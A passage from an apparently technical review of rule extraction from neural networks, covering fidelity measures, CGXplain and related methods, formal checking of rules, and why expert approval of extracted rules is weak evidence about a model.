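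Fidelity has to be reported for each group, because an overall figure can mislead. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found that fidelity for disadvantaged groups was often much lower than the average, by up to 21%. Suppose rules match a network's predictions for only 74% of applicants in a minority that makes up a tenth of the total, and for 94% of the rest. The overall fidelity is 92%, but the rules disagree with the network about one time in four for the people an auditor is most likely to ask about.

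### CGXplain: using the network's hidden layers

A method that examines the network's interior might stay closer to its reasons. Hemker, Shams and Jamnik (2023), in *CGXPLAIN*, combined this idea with the column generation of Dash and colleagues. Their method has five steps:

1. Fit column-generation rules to the network's predictions, with a penalty for each clause and each condition.
2. Mark the training cases on which these rules disagree with the network, and record the output of every hidden unit for every case.
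3. For each hidden layer, run column generation again, with the units' outputs as the features and the marks as the labels. A resulting clause might be "unit 3 above 0.7 AND unit 9 below 0.2".
4. Translate that clause into the original features. The algorithm builds candidate clauses from the binarised inputs and picks the one whose answers differ least from those of the hidden clause.
5. Add the translated clause to the rule set only if this raises fidelity.

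The first step alone is the extraction procedure for BRCG, and Hemker and colleagues call it CGX-ped (for "pedagogical"). They call the full method CGX-dec (for "decompositional").

Suppose the rules from the first step disagree with the network on 40 of 1,000 applicants. A clause derived from the hidden layers, once translated, changes the rules' answer from "no" to "yes" for 38 applicants. The network answers "yes" for 30 of them and "no" for 8, so disagreements fall from 40 to 18 and fidelity rises from 96% to 98.2%. The algorithm therefore keeps the clause. Adding a clause to a DNF can only change a "no" to a "yes", so this step can correct missed positives but not false positives.

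Step 5 guarantees that the full method never has lower fidelity on the fitting cases than the first step alone, but it does not check whether the new clause uses the same features as the network. In the example with late payments and overdrafts, the two columns are identical, so both translations of a hidden clause would have the same error. The hidden units' recorded outputs can't show which feature the network uses, because they come from the same 1,000 applicants. Only examining the network's weights or running it on altered inputs can show this.

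Hemker and colleagues tested the method on five data sets. XOR is a synthetic data set with ten features between 0 and 1, where the answer is "yes" when exactly one of the first two is above one half. The others are the Magic telescope data, the FICO credit data and two breast cancer tasks that use about 1,000 features, mainly measures of gene activity. One task is to predict whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors, and the other its tissue type. They trained the network on five random splits of each data set.

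They compared CGXplain with several methods, including column-generation rules learned from the true labels and ECLAIRE, from *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*. ECLAIRE also uses hidden layers but builds its rules from decision trees. The table gives fidelity to the network in per cent, with the average number of rules in brackets.

| Data | Rules from true labels | CGX-ped | CGX-dec | ECLAIRE |
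|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 78.0 (5.2) | 92.4 (3.6) | 92.4 (3.6) | 91.4 (87.0) |
| Magic | 85.7 (5.2) | 90.4 (5.0) | 91.5 (7.4) | 87.4 (392.2) |
| Receptor status | 92.1 (5.0) | 93.7 (4.2) | 94.7 (5.9) | 94.7 (48.3) |
| Tissue type | 88.5 (4.0) | 89.1 (5.2) | 89.6 (6.8) | 89.4 (30.0) |
| FICO | 86.4 (3.3) | 91.1 (3.6) | 92.4 (5.1) | 66.5 (161.0) |

ECLAIRE's reported fidelity on FICO is probably a misprint. The paper lists ECLAIRE's accuracy there as 84.9%, far above the network's accuracy of just over 70%, so the fidelity and accuracy figures may have been swapped.

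CGX-dec's strongest result is its small number of rules. It matched or exceeded ECLAIRE's fidelity on every data set with at most a quarter as many rules, and on Magic with about a fiftieth as many. Using the hidden layers added only 0.5 to 1.3 points of fidelity on the four real data sets and nothing on XOR. Fitting the rules to the network's predictions instead of the true labels added more on all five data sets, including 4.7 points on both Magic and FICO. Hemker and colleagues suggest that hidden layers help more on harder tasks, and they did help most on FICO, where the network was least accurate.

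The fidelity on tissue type is hard to interpret. About 91.3% of the patients have the more common type, so always predicting that type would be right more often than any of the rule sets in the study. It might also match the network about as well as the rule sets do.

On XOR, the rules from the first step were right on 96.7% of cases but agreed with the network on only 92.4%. Because they were wrong on 3.3% of cases and disagreed with the network on 7.6%, the rules were right and the network was wrong on at least 4.3%. The rules had nearly recovered the formula behind the labels. They describe the task better than they describe the network, although Hemker and colleagues fitted them to the network's predictions.

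When the extraction was repeated with different random seeds on the same network and data, CGXplain returned identical rules each time, while ECLAIRE's rules changed. This stability removes one source of confusion for users, but a new sample of cases could still change the rules. Stable rules can also give the wrong reason, since a solver that breaks ties in a fixed way could return "overdraft" every time.

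### What an overlap between feature rankings can show

Hemker and colleagues use "alignment" for two things, fidelity and agreement about which features matter. To measure the second, they ranked the features by their importance in the rules and compared this ranking with one for the network, which they obtained by combining many local explanations from SHAP and LIME. Their score, ranked biased overlap, gives the top of the lists the most weight:

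overlap = (1 − p) × (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …)

Here A₁ is 1 if the lists have the same first feature and 0 otherwise, A₂ is the share of the top two features that the lists have in common, and so on. The number p, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the weights shrink.

Suppose the rules rank overdraft first, then income and age, while the network ranks late payment first, then income and age. The share of features the lists have in common is 0 for the top one, 1/2 for the top two and 2/3 for all three. With p = 0.5 and scores scaled so that identical lists of three score 1, the overlap is 0.24. If the lists differed only in third place, it would be 0.95.

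CGX-dec's overlap was 10–20% higher than ECLAIRE's on all five data sets. Hemker and colleagues did not report the overlap for CGX-ped, so it is unclear whether the hidden layers were responsible for the difference. Shorter rules or column generation itself may have been enough to produce it.

The network's ranking is also an estimate. SHAP and LIME compute it by altering inputs and observing the outputs, without examining the hidden units. When features are correlated, the result depends on the version of SHAP. Some versions replace a feature's value with values from other cases, which breaks the correlation, so they would assign the overdraft no importance. Others preserve the correlation and would assign it some importance even though the network ignores it.

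A ranking also doesn't show how a model uses each feature. Debt could rank first for two models even if high debt pushes their predictions in opposite directions. High overlap between rankings therefore rules out only some kinds of mismatch, though low overlap is still a good reason to investigate.

REM-D, CGXplain's predecessor, followed the network's structure more closely. In *REM*, Shams, Dimanov and colleagues split the network into pairs of neighbouring layers and used the tree learner C5.0 to fit rules from each layer to the next. They then merged these rules until only the original features remained. Merging can produce many rules. If a clause has three conditions on hidden units, and each condition can be met by any of four clauses from the layer before, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations.

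REM-D was tested on the same two breast cancer tasks. Its fidelity was 88.4% with 137 rules on tissue type and 92.6% with 103 rules on receptor status. CGX-dec did slightly better with six or seven rules, though on separately trained networks. REM-D's intermediate rules describe real units in the network, which helps anyone who wants to trace a prediction through the layers. But each set of rules is still fitted to recorded values, so REM-D cannot distinguish two identical columns either.

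*Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model* builds feature importance directly into the rules. Its algorithm takes a ranking of the original model's features and grows one rule per case. It first considers only conditions on the most important feature, then also considers conditions on the second, and so on. The ranking can be global, based on how much the model's performance drops when one feature's values are shuffled, or local, based on SHAP values for each case.

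The researchers tested whether rules that agree with a model also use the same features, using 30 data sets and three kinds of original model. They compared the features in each rule with the same number of top features from the model's ranking, dividing the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one.

| Original model | Overlap without a ranking | With a global ranking | With local rankings |
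|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Support vector machine | 0.25 | 0.71 | – |
| XGBoost | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The first column is some of the best evidence that rules can agree with a model's outputs without using the same features. Without a ranking, the rules matched the models well on test cases, with a kappa of 0.82 or 0.83, yet their average feature overlap was at most 0.25. The score exaggerates the mismatch somewhat because it compares only the top two features, so a rule that uses the model's third and fourth most important features scores 0.

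The improvement is harder to judge because the researchers scored the rules against the same kind of ranking that the algorithm took as input. A separate measure of importance, or a test that altered the features, would have been more convincing. Agreement with the model's predictions also fell, slightly with local rankings and clearly with a global one.

A rule can use the right feature but put the wrong condition on it. In a case study on credit data, the method explained one prediction of "good" with a single condition, that the instalment lies between 75.18 and 76.12. The instalment ranked second in importance for that customer, so the choice of feature was sensible. But the model is unlikely to approve people because their instalment falls in such a narrow range. The limits probably reflect which customers were in the data.

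### Testing a rule by intervening on the network

Biloš and colleagues required more than matching outputs in their 2026 study of tabular foundation models, the pretrained networks that read a whole labelled table. They counted a candidate rule as a faithful surrogate if it met four criteria:

- Its probabilities have an average correlation of at least 0.85 with the network's.
- Its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the network's.
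- Its answers agree with the network's with a kappa of at least 0.8.
- It still matches the network after an intervention that preserves only the parts the rule names.

The candidates are short procedures instead of if-then rules. One is a vote among the labelled rows, weighted by the network's attention, which is how strongly it draws on each row when it classifies a new one. The other assigns a new row to the class with the nearest average representation. The study lists six combinations of network and task:

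| Network and task | Candidate rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, up to a moderate number of classes | attention vote | met all four criteria |
| TabPFNv2, ten classes | attention vote | failed on probabilities, borderline on accuracy and kappa |
| TabPFNv2, predicting numbers | attention vote | met the three that apply |
| TabICL, classes | nearest average | met all four criteria |
| TabICLv2, predicting numbers | nearest average (linear form) | failed on probabilities and accuracy |
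| Mitra, classes | attention vote | 4.5 points less accurate, over the limit |

Two of the six therefore passed every test, one passed every test that applies to it, and three did not pass. TabPFNv2 passed only when the hardest tasks were left out. Over all 49 classification data sets, the vote was 5 points less accurate than the network.

All six passed the intervention test, including the three that fell short on other criteria. The evidence for this criterion is weaker than its wording suggests. For TabPFNv2, the researchers made the network spread its attention evenly over all rows at the layer that the rule describes. Accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, the same as always giving one answer. The network evidently needs that attention pattern, but Biloš and colleagues acknowledge that other parts may contribute too. To show that the vote is sufficient, they would have had to disable everything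 else and find that the predictions stayed the same.

The rules are presented only as simple descriptions that a test could refute, not as accounts of the internal computation. They still proved useful for debugging. If a network compares distances to class averages, replacing every value with its rank in the column should reduce its accuracy, because ranks keep the order but lose the distances. This change lowered TabICLv2's accuracy by 10.1 points and TabPFNv2's by 8.0 points. Mitra's fell by only 0.4 points, because its first stage already converts the values in a similar way. This supports the reply to Rudin that an imperfect summary can help engineers find faults.

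An analyst can run a comparable test on BRCG's rules without seeing inside the network. For applicants who satisfy a clause, the analyst keeps the features the clause names, replaces the others with values from randomly chosen applicants, and runs the network again. If the clause contains the real reason, most of the network's answers should stay the same. The overdraft rule from the earlier example would fail. All the altered applicants would have an overdraft, but only 40% would have a late payment, so the network would rate only 40% as high risk.

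### Checking rules on every possible input

A stronger test is to prove that a rule holds for every input, including unobserved combinations. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) studies how hard this is for networks of ReLU units, which pass on a positive sum and otherwise output zero, and for Boolean networks, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1.

For both kinds of network, deciding whether a set of if-then rules holds is co-NP-complete. A single input that breaks a rule refutes it, and running the network on that input confirms this quickly. But no known algorithm can quickly prove, for every network, that no such input exists. The same is true of rules about weighted sums, rules of the form "at least 3 of these 5 conditions", and rules stating that an output never falls when certain inputs rise.

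Wurm's proof for ReLU networks starts from the standard hard problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. It converts the formula into a network whose output reaches 1 exactly when such a choice exists, so the rule "the output stays below 1" holds exactly when none does. A fast method for checking rules would therefore also quickly decide whether a formula can be satisfied.

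The proof also indicates how the work of checking a rule grows with the number of hidden units. Once we fix which ReLU units are on and which are off, the network reduces to a weighted sum, and a standard linear solver can quickly check whether any input with that pattern breaks the rule. A naive check has to go through every pattern, and each extra unit doubles the number of patterns. Ten units have 1,024 patterns and 20 have about a million. A ReLU network with 144 hidden units, the same number as in the networks REM-D decomposed, has about 2 × 10⁴³.

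Exact checking is therefore realistic for small networks. If the inputs are 20 yes/no features, the analyst can run all 1,048,576 combinations, however many units the network has. For larger networks, good solvers can discard many patterns at once, so some checks finish quickly. This is consistent with co-NP-completeness, which concerns the worst case, but nobody can count on a quick check for a particular network.

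Extracted rules with a fidelity below 100% do not fully describe the model, because they disagree with it on some inputs. Single clauses may still hold for every input, so they are worth checking individually. If a solver proves that the network rates everyone with a late payment as high risk, no other feature can change that rating. The clause "overdraft" would fail the same check, because an applicant with an overdraft and no late payment is a counterexample.

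A proven clause can still contain an unnecessary condition. "Late payment AND overdraft" also holds for every input, even though overdrafts don't affect the network's output. To find unnecessary conditions, the analyst has to remove each condition in turn and check whether the shorter clause still holds.

Wurm also proves that no finite set of if-then rules can fully determine a ReLU network's numerical output unless that output is constant. Wherever the output varies, a slightly different network can satisfy the same rules. This limits BRCG less, because its rules describe only the classifier's final yes-or-no decision.

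An analyst who cannot prove that a clause always holds can still search for counterexamples. If the model gives the predicted answer for all of 3,000 randomly generated inputs that satisfy the clause, the analyst can be 95% confident that the clause fails on no more than about 0.1% of inputs generated in the same way. For the overdraft rule, this test would reveal the mistake almost at once if the inputs varied the two features separately, but never if the two features always went together.

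## If experts approve the rules, what has been verified?

An expert who approves an extracted rule confirms that it fits what people in the field know. The expert cannot tell from reading the rule whether the model follows it.

Suppose a hospital extracts this rule from a neural network: pneumonia patients over 80 with low blood pressure are at high risk of dying. A doctor reads it and says "yes". That answer could refer to any of three questions:

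- Is the rule true of patients?
- Is it useful? A true rule may be too obvious to help, or may apply too late for anyone to act.
- Does the network follow it?

Training and experience help the doctor with the first two. As for the third, one network might follow the rule while another relies on the number of drugs a patient takes. If extraction yields the same rule for both, the doctor has no reason to answer differently. To tell them apart, the doctor would need information about the networks themselves, such as their predictions for altered patient records.

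An accurate network has probably learned true patterns, so a true rule is more likely to describe it than a false one. But a network can be very accurate without learning all the true rules. Steging, Renooij and Verheij showed this in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2021), using invented data on a welfare benefit with six known conditions, such as reaching pension age and being married to a hospital patient. Of the 64 features, 52 were irrelevant. The networks were right about 99% of the time, but test cases that isolated a single condition showed that they had not properly learned all six.

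A network can be highly accurate while ignoring a condition that the law requires. Suppose claimants must meet six conditions to be eligible, half of them do, and the rest are spread evenly over the 63 ways to fail at least one. A network that ignores one condition is wrong only about people who fail that condition alone, or one in 63 of the ineligible, so its accuracy is 99.2%. On a test where every claimant meets the other five conditions and half are eligible, its accuracy would be 50%. A lawyer would be right to approve the six conditions as the law, but they would not describe this network.

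### Plausible rules and faithful rules

A rule is plausible if it fits what experts know, and faithful if the model follows it. All four combinations occur. All the examples below except the asthma one come from work described earlier.

| | The model follows the rule | The model does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Turn when lava is ahead (the grid agent did so 99% of the time) | Turn when a wall is ahead (58% of the time) |
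| Implausible | Asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia | Approve a loan if the instalment is between 75.18 and 76.12 (probably not the model's reason) |

An expert's verdict places a rule in one of the two rows. Someone who wants to know about the model needs the column.

The asthma rule comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). A rule learner trained on patient records, not on another model's predictions, found that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom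 to admit would have denied asthma patients the care that had kept them alive.

Neural networks trained on the same records had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.) The project still chose logistic regression for use with patients, because the networks had presumably learned the asthma pattern too and nobody could tell what else they had learned. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a readable model that adds up one curve per feature and a few terms for pairs of features. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and the model definitely followed this rule because the asthma term was part of the sum.

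A doctor who rejected the rule would have been right about the disease, but a researcher who then deleted it as a bad explanation would have discarded an accurate warning about the model. Vilone and Longo (2021), in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*, argue more generally that a conflict between extracted rules and expert knowledge can be an essential sign of a problem in the black box. It can also be a sign of poor extraction, as it probably is for the instalment rule. Researchers can find out which by running the model again, for example on patient records changed only by adding asthma.

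BRCG could express the asthma flaw in a form that doctors would approve. Suppose a network rates everyone over 80 as high risk unless they have asthma. Fitted to the "high risk" answer, BRCG would produce the clause "age over 80 AND no asthma". Every patient this clause covers really is at high risk, so a doctor who checks it against those patients will agree with it, even though it wrongly leaves out patients over 80 who have asthma. A second rule set, fitted to the "low risk" answer, would contain the clause "asthma", which no doctor would accept. For expert review, BRCG is therefore worth running once for each answer.

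### How well experts judge rules

Many expert reviews concern rules learned directly from data. These rules are themselves the model, so the only questions are whether they are true and useful, and an expert's opinion can be a poor guide even to those.

In *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients*, Trojan, Laurenzi and colleagues (2024) wanted to predict unplanned hospital stays and visits to the doctor from symptom diaries that 214 patients kept on a phone app. They ran RIPPER on the diaries, weighting a missed alarm ten times as heavily as a false one, and obtained seven rules. Two oncologists, each with more than 20 years of experience and both among the paper's authors, considered six of the seven reasonable and useful. They had reservations about some of the six. For example, they would have wanted a blood test before raising an alarm under a rule about slight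 fever and reduced well-being.

The researchers also learned rules from 85% of the diary entries and tested them on the rest, which came from other patients. The rules caught 6 of the 32 entries that called for an alarm and raised 122 false alarms. Only about 5% of the alarms were right, though that is nearly four times the rate for entries picked at random. Under the penalties the researchers had set for errors, the rules did slightly worse than a system that never raises an alarm (a total penalty of 382 against 320).

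An expert had already written down seven combinations of symptoms that should signal trouble, such as fever, fatigue, joint pain and cough together. They are medically sensible, but they detected none of the 54 recorded visits. Trojan and colleagues think the expert's knowledge needs to be supplemented with details from the data, such as better thresholds for how severe a symptom has to be.

A radiologist's verdicts in an older project also differed from the test results. Vityaev, Kovalerchuk and colleagues (2011), in *Probabilistic Dynamic Logic of Phenomena and Cognition*, learned rules about calcium deposits in the breast from 156 cases. These rules, too, came from data. The radiologist commented on three of them:

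| Rule | Accuracy on test cases | Radiologist's comment |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30 deposits, total volume over 5 cm³, moderate density: malignant | 100% | Might have promise, but risky |
| 10 to 20 deposits per cm³, marked variation in shape, moderate irregularity: malignant | 100% | Would trust it |
| Moderate variation in size, mild variation in shape, mild irregularity: benign | 92.9% | Would trust it |

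*LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (Kovalerchuk and Fegley, 2025) reviews the project and reports that the radiologist's own version of the first rule also required an irregular shape. The radiologist may have known of harmless deposits that were not among the 156 cases, or the extra condition may have been unnecessary. The comment and the score alone are not enough to determine which is true, though more cases could settle it.

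The project also tried to write down the radiologist's own rules. The researchers described imaginary cases by 11 yes/no features and asked whether each was suspicious. These features allow 2,048 cases, too many to ask about, so the researchers grouped the features under a few broader ones, such as "shape and density", and assumed that an extra warning sign never makes a case less suspicious. If a case with two signs is suspicious, every case with those two and more must be too. This reduced the work to 13 questions for the overall diagnosis, 12 for shape and density and a handful for the amount of calcium. The answers gave a formula of ANDs and ORs much like BRCG's. For example, the amount of calcium is suspicious if its volume is large, or if the total number of deposits and the number per cubic centimetre are both high.

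The researchers then compared these rules, all of which came from the radiologist's own answers, with the radiologist's actual diagnoses in 30 cases. The rules matched 18 of the diagnoses, and the other 12 depended on features outside the list of 11. The radiologist was in effect the black box, and the rules had a fidelity of 60%, though with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from about 41% to 77%. If people can endorse rules that miss much of how they make their own decisions, their endorsement is weak evidence that a set of rules describes a network faithfully.

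### Reasons found afterwards

Experts may approve a rule because they can think of an explanation after seeing it. In *A Hybrid Model for 30-Day Syncope Prognosis Prediction in the Emergency Department*, Dipaola, Gatti and colleagues (2023) searched the records of 266 people who had fainted for combinations of up to three features that raised or lowered the risk of a serious event within 30 days. Two physicians among the authors discarded the rules without a clear clinical meaning and kept 20. Adding these to an XGBoost model raised its AUC from 0.73 to 0.81.

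The search covered all 266 patients, including those on whom the researchers later tested the result. There are more than 7,000 combinations of up to three of the 35 features, and only 45 patients had a serious event, so some combinations will have fitted the data by chance. The physicians could remove only the coincidences that looked odd. In the approved rules, not having fainted in the past year raises the risk. A doctor can explain this, since people who faint often may have a harmless cause, but the opposite finding would be just as easy to explain.

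Approval of a whole rule can also hide doubts about its parts. In *CRTRE* (2024), nine doctors from three hospital departments rated, on a scale of 1 to 4, how strongly they agreed that each rule learned from patient data contained a causal relationship. One rule for heart disease received a 4 even though one of its five conditions is normal blood pressure, which is hardly a cause of heart disease. Asking about each condition separately would have given a clearer answer.

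In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2020), Gennatas and colleagues avoided hindsight by having experts make predictions. They learned 126 rules about deaths in intensive care from patient data, then asked 15 clinicians to estimate how the risk of the patients each rule described compared with the average. They checked these estimates against the records, and the rules with the largest disagreements led them to a miscoded variable and a hidden confounder (an unrecorded factor that distorts a pattern, as intensive care did for asthma). According to Trojan and colleagues, the clinicians' input improved predictions on a separate sample of data but not on the ordinary test set. This is good evidence that experts can tell which patterns hold beyond one data set, but it still concerns patients, because the study had no other model for the rules to describe.

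### Reviews of rules taken from a model

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, started from a random forest trained to warn of dangerous drops in blood pressure or oxygen among intensive-care patients. They took 3,198 rules from its trees and reduced them to 389 with a statistical selection method. Three experts then scored each rule's plausibility from 1 to 3, and the researchers dropped rules that had both the lowest plausibility score and an accuracy in the bottom third. The set fell to 180 rules, but this criterion can have removed at most 130, so other exclusions, such as those of rules with contradictory trends, must account for the rest. Finally, 15 experts reviewed the cases in which each rule had raised an alarm and voted on which features to add or change, and the researchers then re-optimised the thresholds.

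On patients from another hospital, the final rules had an F1-score of 0.53, against 0.48 for the forest at its best cut-off. The rules caught 1,045 of 2,529 events, typically only 20 minutes ahead. The experts' edits may not account for all of the improvement, because the same step also re-optimised the thresholds. Testing a version with new thresholds but no expert edits would have shown how much the edits contributed.

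The edited rules are probably a better warning system than the forest, but they describe the forest less accurately than the rules the researchers started with. Wang and colleagues report how well the rules and the forest predict events, but not how often their alarms coincide. That suits their aim of replacing the forest, but an auditor checking whether the forest had learned something dangerous would most need the implausible rules, which the plausibility score penalised. A team that wants both a description and a replacement should keep an unedited copy of the extracted rules.

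A written protocol can take the place of a panel of experts. In *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols for Enhanced Interpretability*, Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues (2024) used data on 768 women and a diabetes protocol with two rules. The protocol classifies a woman as diabetic if her body mass index (BMI) is at least 30 and her blood glucose is at least 126, and as healthy if her BMI is at most 25 and her glucose is at most 100. It doesn't classify anyone else. The researchers trained one neural network on the data alone and another with extra weight on the cases the protocol gets right.

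The two networks were almost equally accurate, at 76.2% and 76.5%, but they differed much more on the women whom the protocol classified correctly. The first network classified 90.3% of these women correctly, and the second 96.5%. A clinic that switched from the protocol to the first network would therefore misclassify nearly a tenth of the women it used to classify correctly.

Sirocchi and colleagues then extracted decision-tree rules from each network, with a fidelity above 85%, and measured how closely they resembled the protocol. One of their measures cuts each feature at every threshold that appears in any of the rules, then marks which of the resulting intervals a rule allows. Suppose an extracted rule predicts diabetes whenever glucose is at least 140, whatever the BMI:

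| | BMI under 25 | BMI 25–30 | BMI over 30 | Glucose under 100 | Glucose 100–126 | Glucose 126–140 | Glucose over 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Extracted rule | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two rows agree in four of the seven columns, a similarity of 0.57. The researchers calculated this similarity for each woman, using the rules that applied to her, and averaged the results. Rules from the second network were closer to the protocol at every rule set size the researchers tried, from 2 to 12 rules.

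No clinician reviewed these rules, and a network that had discovered something the protocol misses would score lower for it. The experiment is still informative about extraction, because the researchers deliberately made one network follow the protocol more closely and the extracted rules reflected the difference. Few expert reviews include a comparison like this, where a change in the model should change the verdict.

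### Expert reviews of BRCG's rules

We found no study in which experts reviewed rules that BRCG had extracted from a trained model. McCarthy and colleagues extracted rules from a network, but they judged for themselves that the rules about lava and walls were intuitive.

The closest thing to an outside review is the FICO challenge, which a BRCG rule set won. According to FICO, the evaluation considered how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who knew the field but did not see the model's prediction, and how long the explanations took to read through. This tested usefulness, and the winning rules were learned from true labels, so there was no separate model for them to misdescribe.

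Even plausibility is hard to judge without knowing what the features mean. A referee who reviewed the BRCG paper for the NeurIPS conference asked what the features in its FICO example were and why the rule was intuitive. Someone who works in lending might have seen at once why the rule made sense, or found a reason to doubt it.

### When approval is evidence about the model

Approval says something about a model only if experts would be less likely to approve the rules of a worse one. Call a model sound if it relies on reasons that experts would accept, and flawed otherwise. Bayes' rule then gives:

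odds of sound after approval = odds before × (approval rate for sound models / approval rate for flawed models)

Suppose a model is as likely to be sound as flawed, and experts approve 90% of the rule sets that come from sound models. The chance that an approved model is sound depends on how often they also approve rules from flawed ones:

| Approval rate for flawed models | Chance that an approved model is sound |
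|---|---|
| 90% | 50% |
| 45% | 67% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 1% | 99% |

In the top row, the experts' approval has added nothing, however experienced they are.

Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment suggests that experts may often approve flawed models. The black box in the experiment used race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani showed people with expertise in the field their rule sets for it and asked whether they would trust the model. Participants were nearly ten times as likely to trust it after reading rules that left out race and gender and mentioned jail terms and missed court dates instead. The model was the same throughout, so the difference in trust came entirely from the choice of rules.

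Experts can reject a model for a flaw only if the extracted rules show the flaw and the experts notice it. Suppose they reject 95% of rule sets that show a flaw and approve 90% of those that show none. If extraction reveals the flaw in nine out of ten flawed models, approval raises the chance that a model is sound from 50% to 87%. If it reveals the flaw in only two out of ten, approval raises that chance to 55%. More careful reading would not help in the second case, because most of the flaws do not appear in the rules.

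BRCG is designed to keep rules short, so it leaves out small flaws in the classifier. Suppose a network wrongly rates 25 of 10,000 patients as low risk, and describing them takes a clause with two conditions. BRCG-light's default penalties will exclude that clause, so experts can approve the rules without seeing the error.

### Tests that a wrong model could fail

Planting a known flaw in a model tests whether rule extraction reveals it. The analyst trains several copies of the model on normal data and several on altered data, for example with most applicants from one district relabelled as refusals. The analyst then checks that the altered copies have the flaw by changing the district in some applications and rerunning the models. Next, the analyst extracts rules from every copy, using the same settings as for the real model, and counts how many of the rule sets mention the district. If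 the rule sets for all 10 of 10 altered copies mention it, the true detection rate is at least 74%, with 95% confidence. If all 20 of 20 do, the rate is at least 86%, with the same confidence.

Nair and colleagues did something similar when they altered training labels and looked for the change in BRCG's new rules, but they knew which rule to look at. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted misleading signals in image data and tested three other kinds of explanation. These were ineffective when users did not know which signal to look for, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some also indicated a flaw in models that had none. A planted-flaw test should therefore include models without a planted flaw, and flaws of several sizes. At least one flaw should involve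 a feature with a close substitute, because BRCG's rules may use the substitute instead.

In the second half of the test, the experts receive the rule sets from normal and altered models in random order, in the same format and at similar lengths. They decide which they would approve without knowing what the flaw is or how many models have it. The two approval rates are the inputs to Bayes' rule. If there are few models, the analyst can instead show the experts pairs of rule sets, one from a normal model and one from an altered model, and ask which model is flawed. Someone who guesses will get at least 15 of 20 pairs right only about 2% of the time. Planted flaws may be easier to spot than real ones, so the measured rates are likely to be somewhat optimistic.

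Experts can also use the rules to predict the model's output on new cases. If a network agrees with doctors' own judgement on 85% of patients, doctors can score 85% by ignoring the rules and predicting what they would decide themselves. The informative cases are the other 15%, along with patients whose records have been altered, for example by adding asthma. One group of doctors should make these predictions with the rules and another without them, because only the difference between the groups is due to the rules.

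Hase and Bansal ran experiments of this kind on text and tabular data in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). They tested five explanation methods, one of which produces if-then rules for single predictions. Few of the methods clearly helped people predict what the model would do. Participants also rated the explanations, but their ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped.
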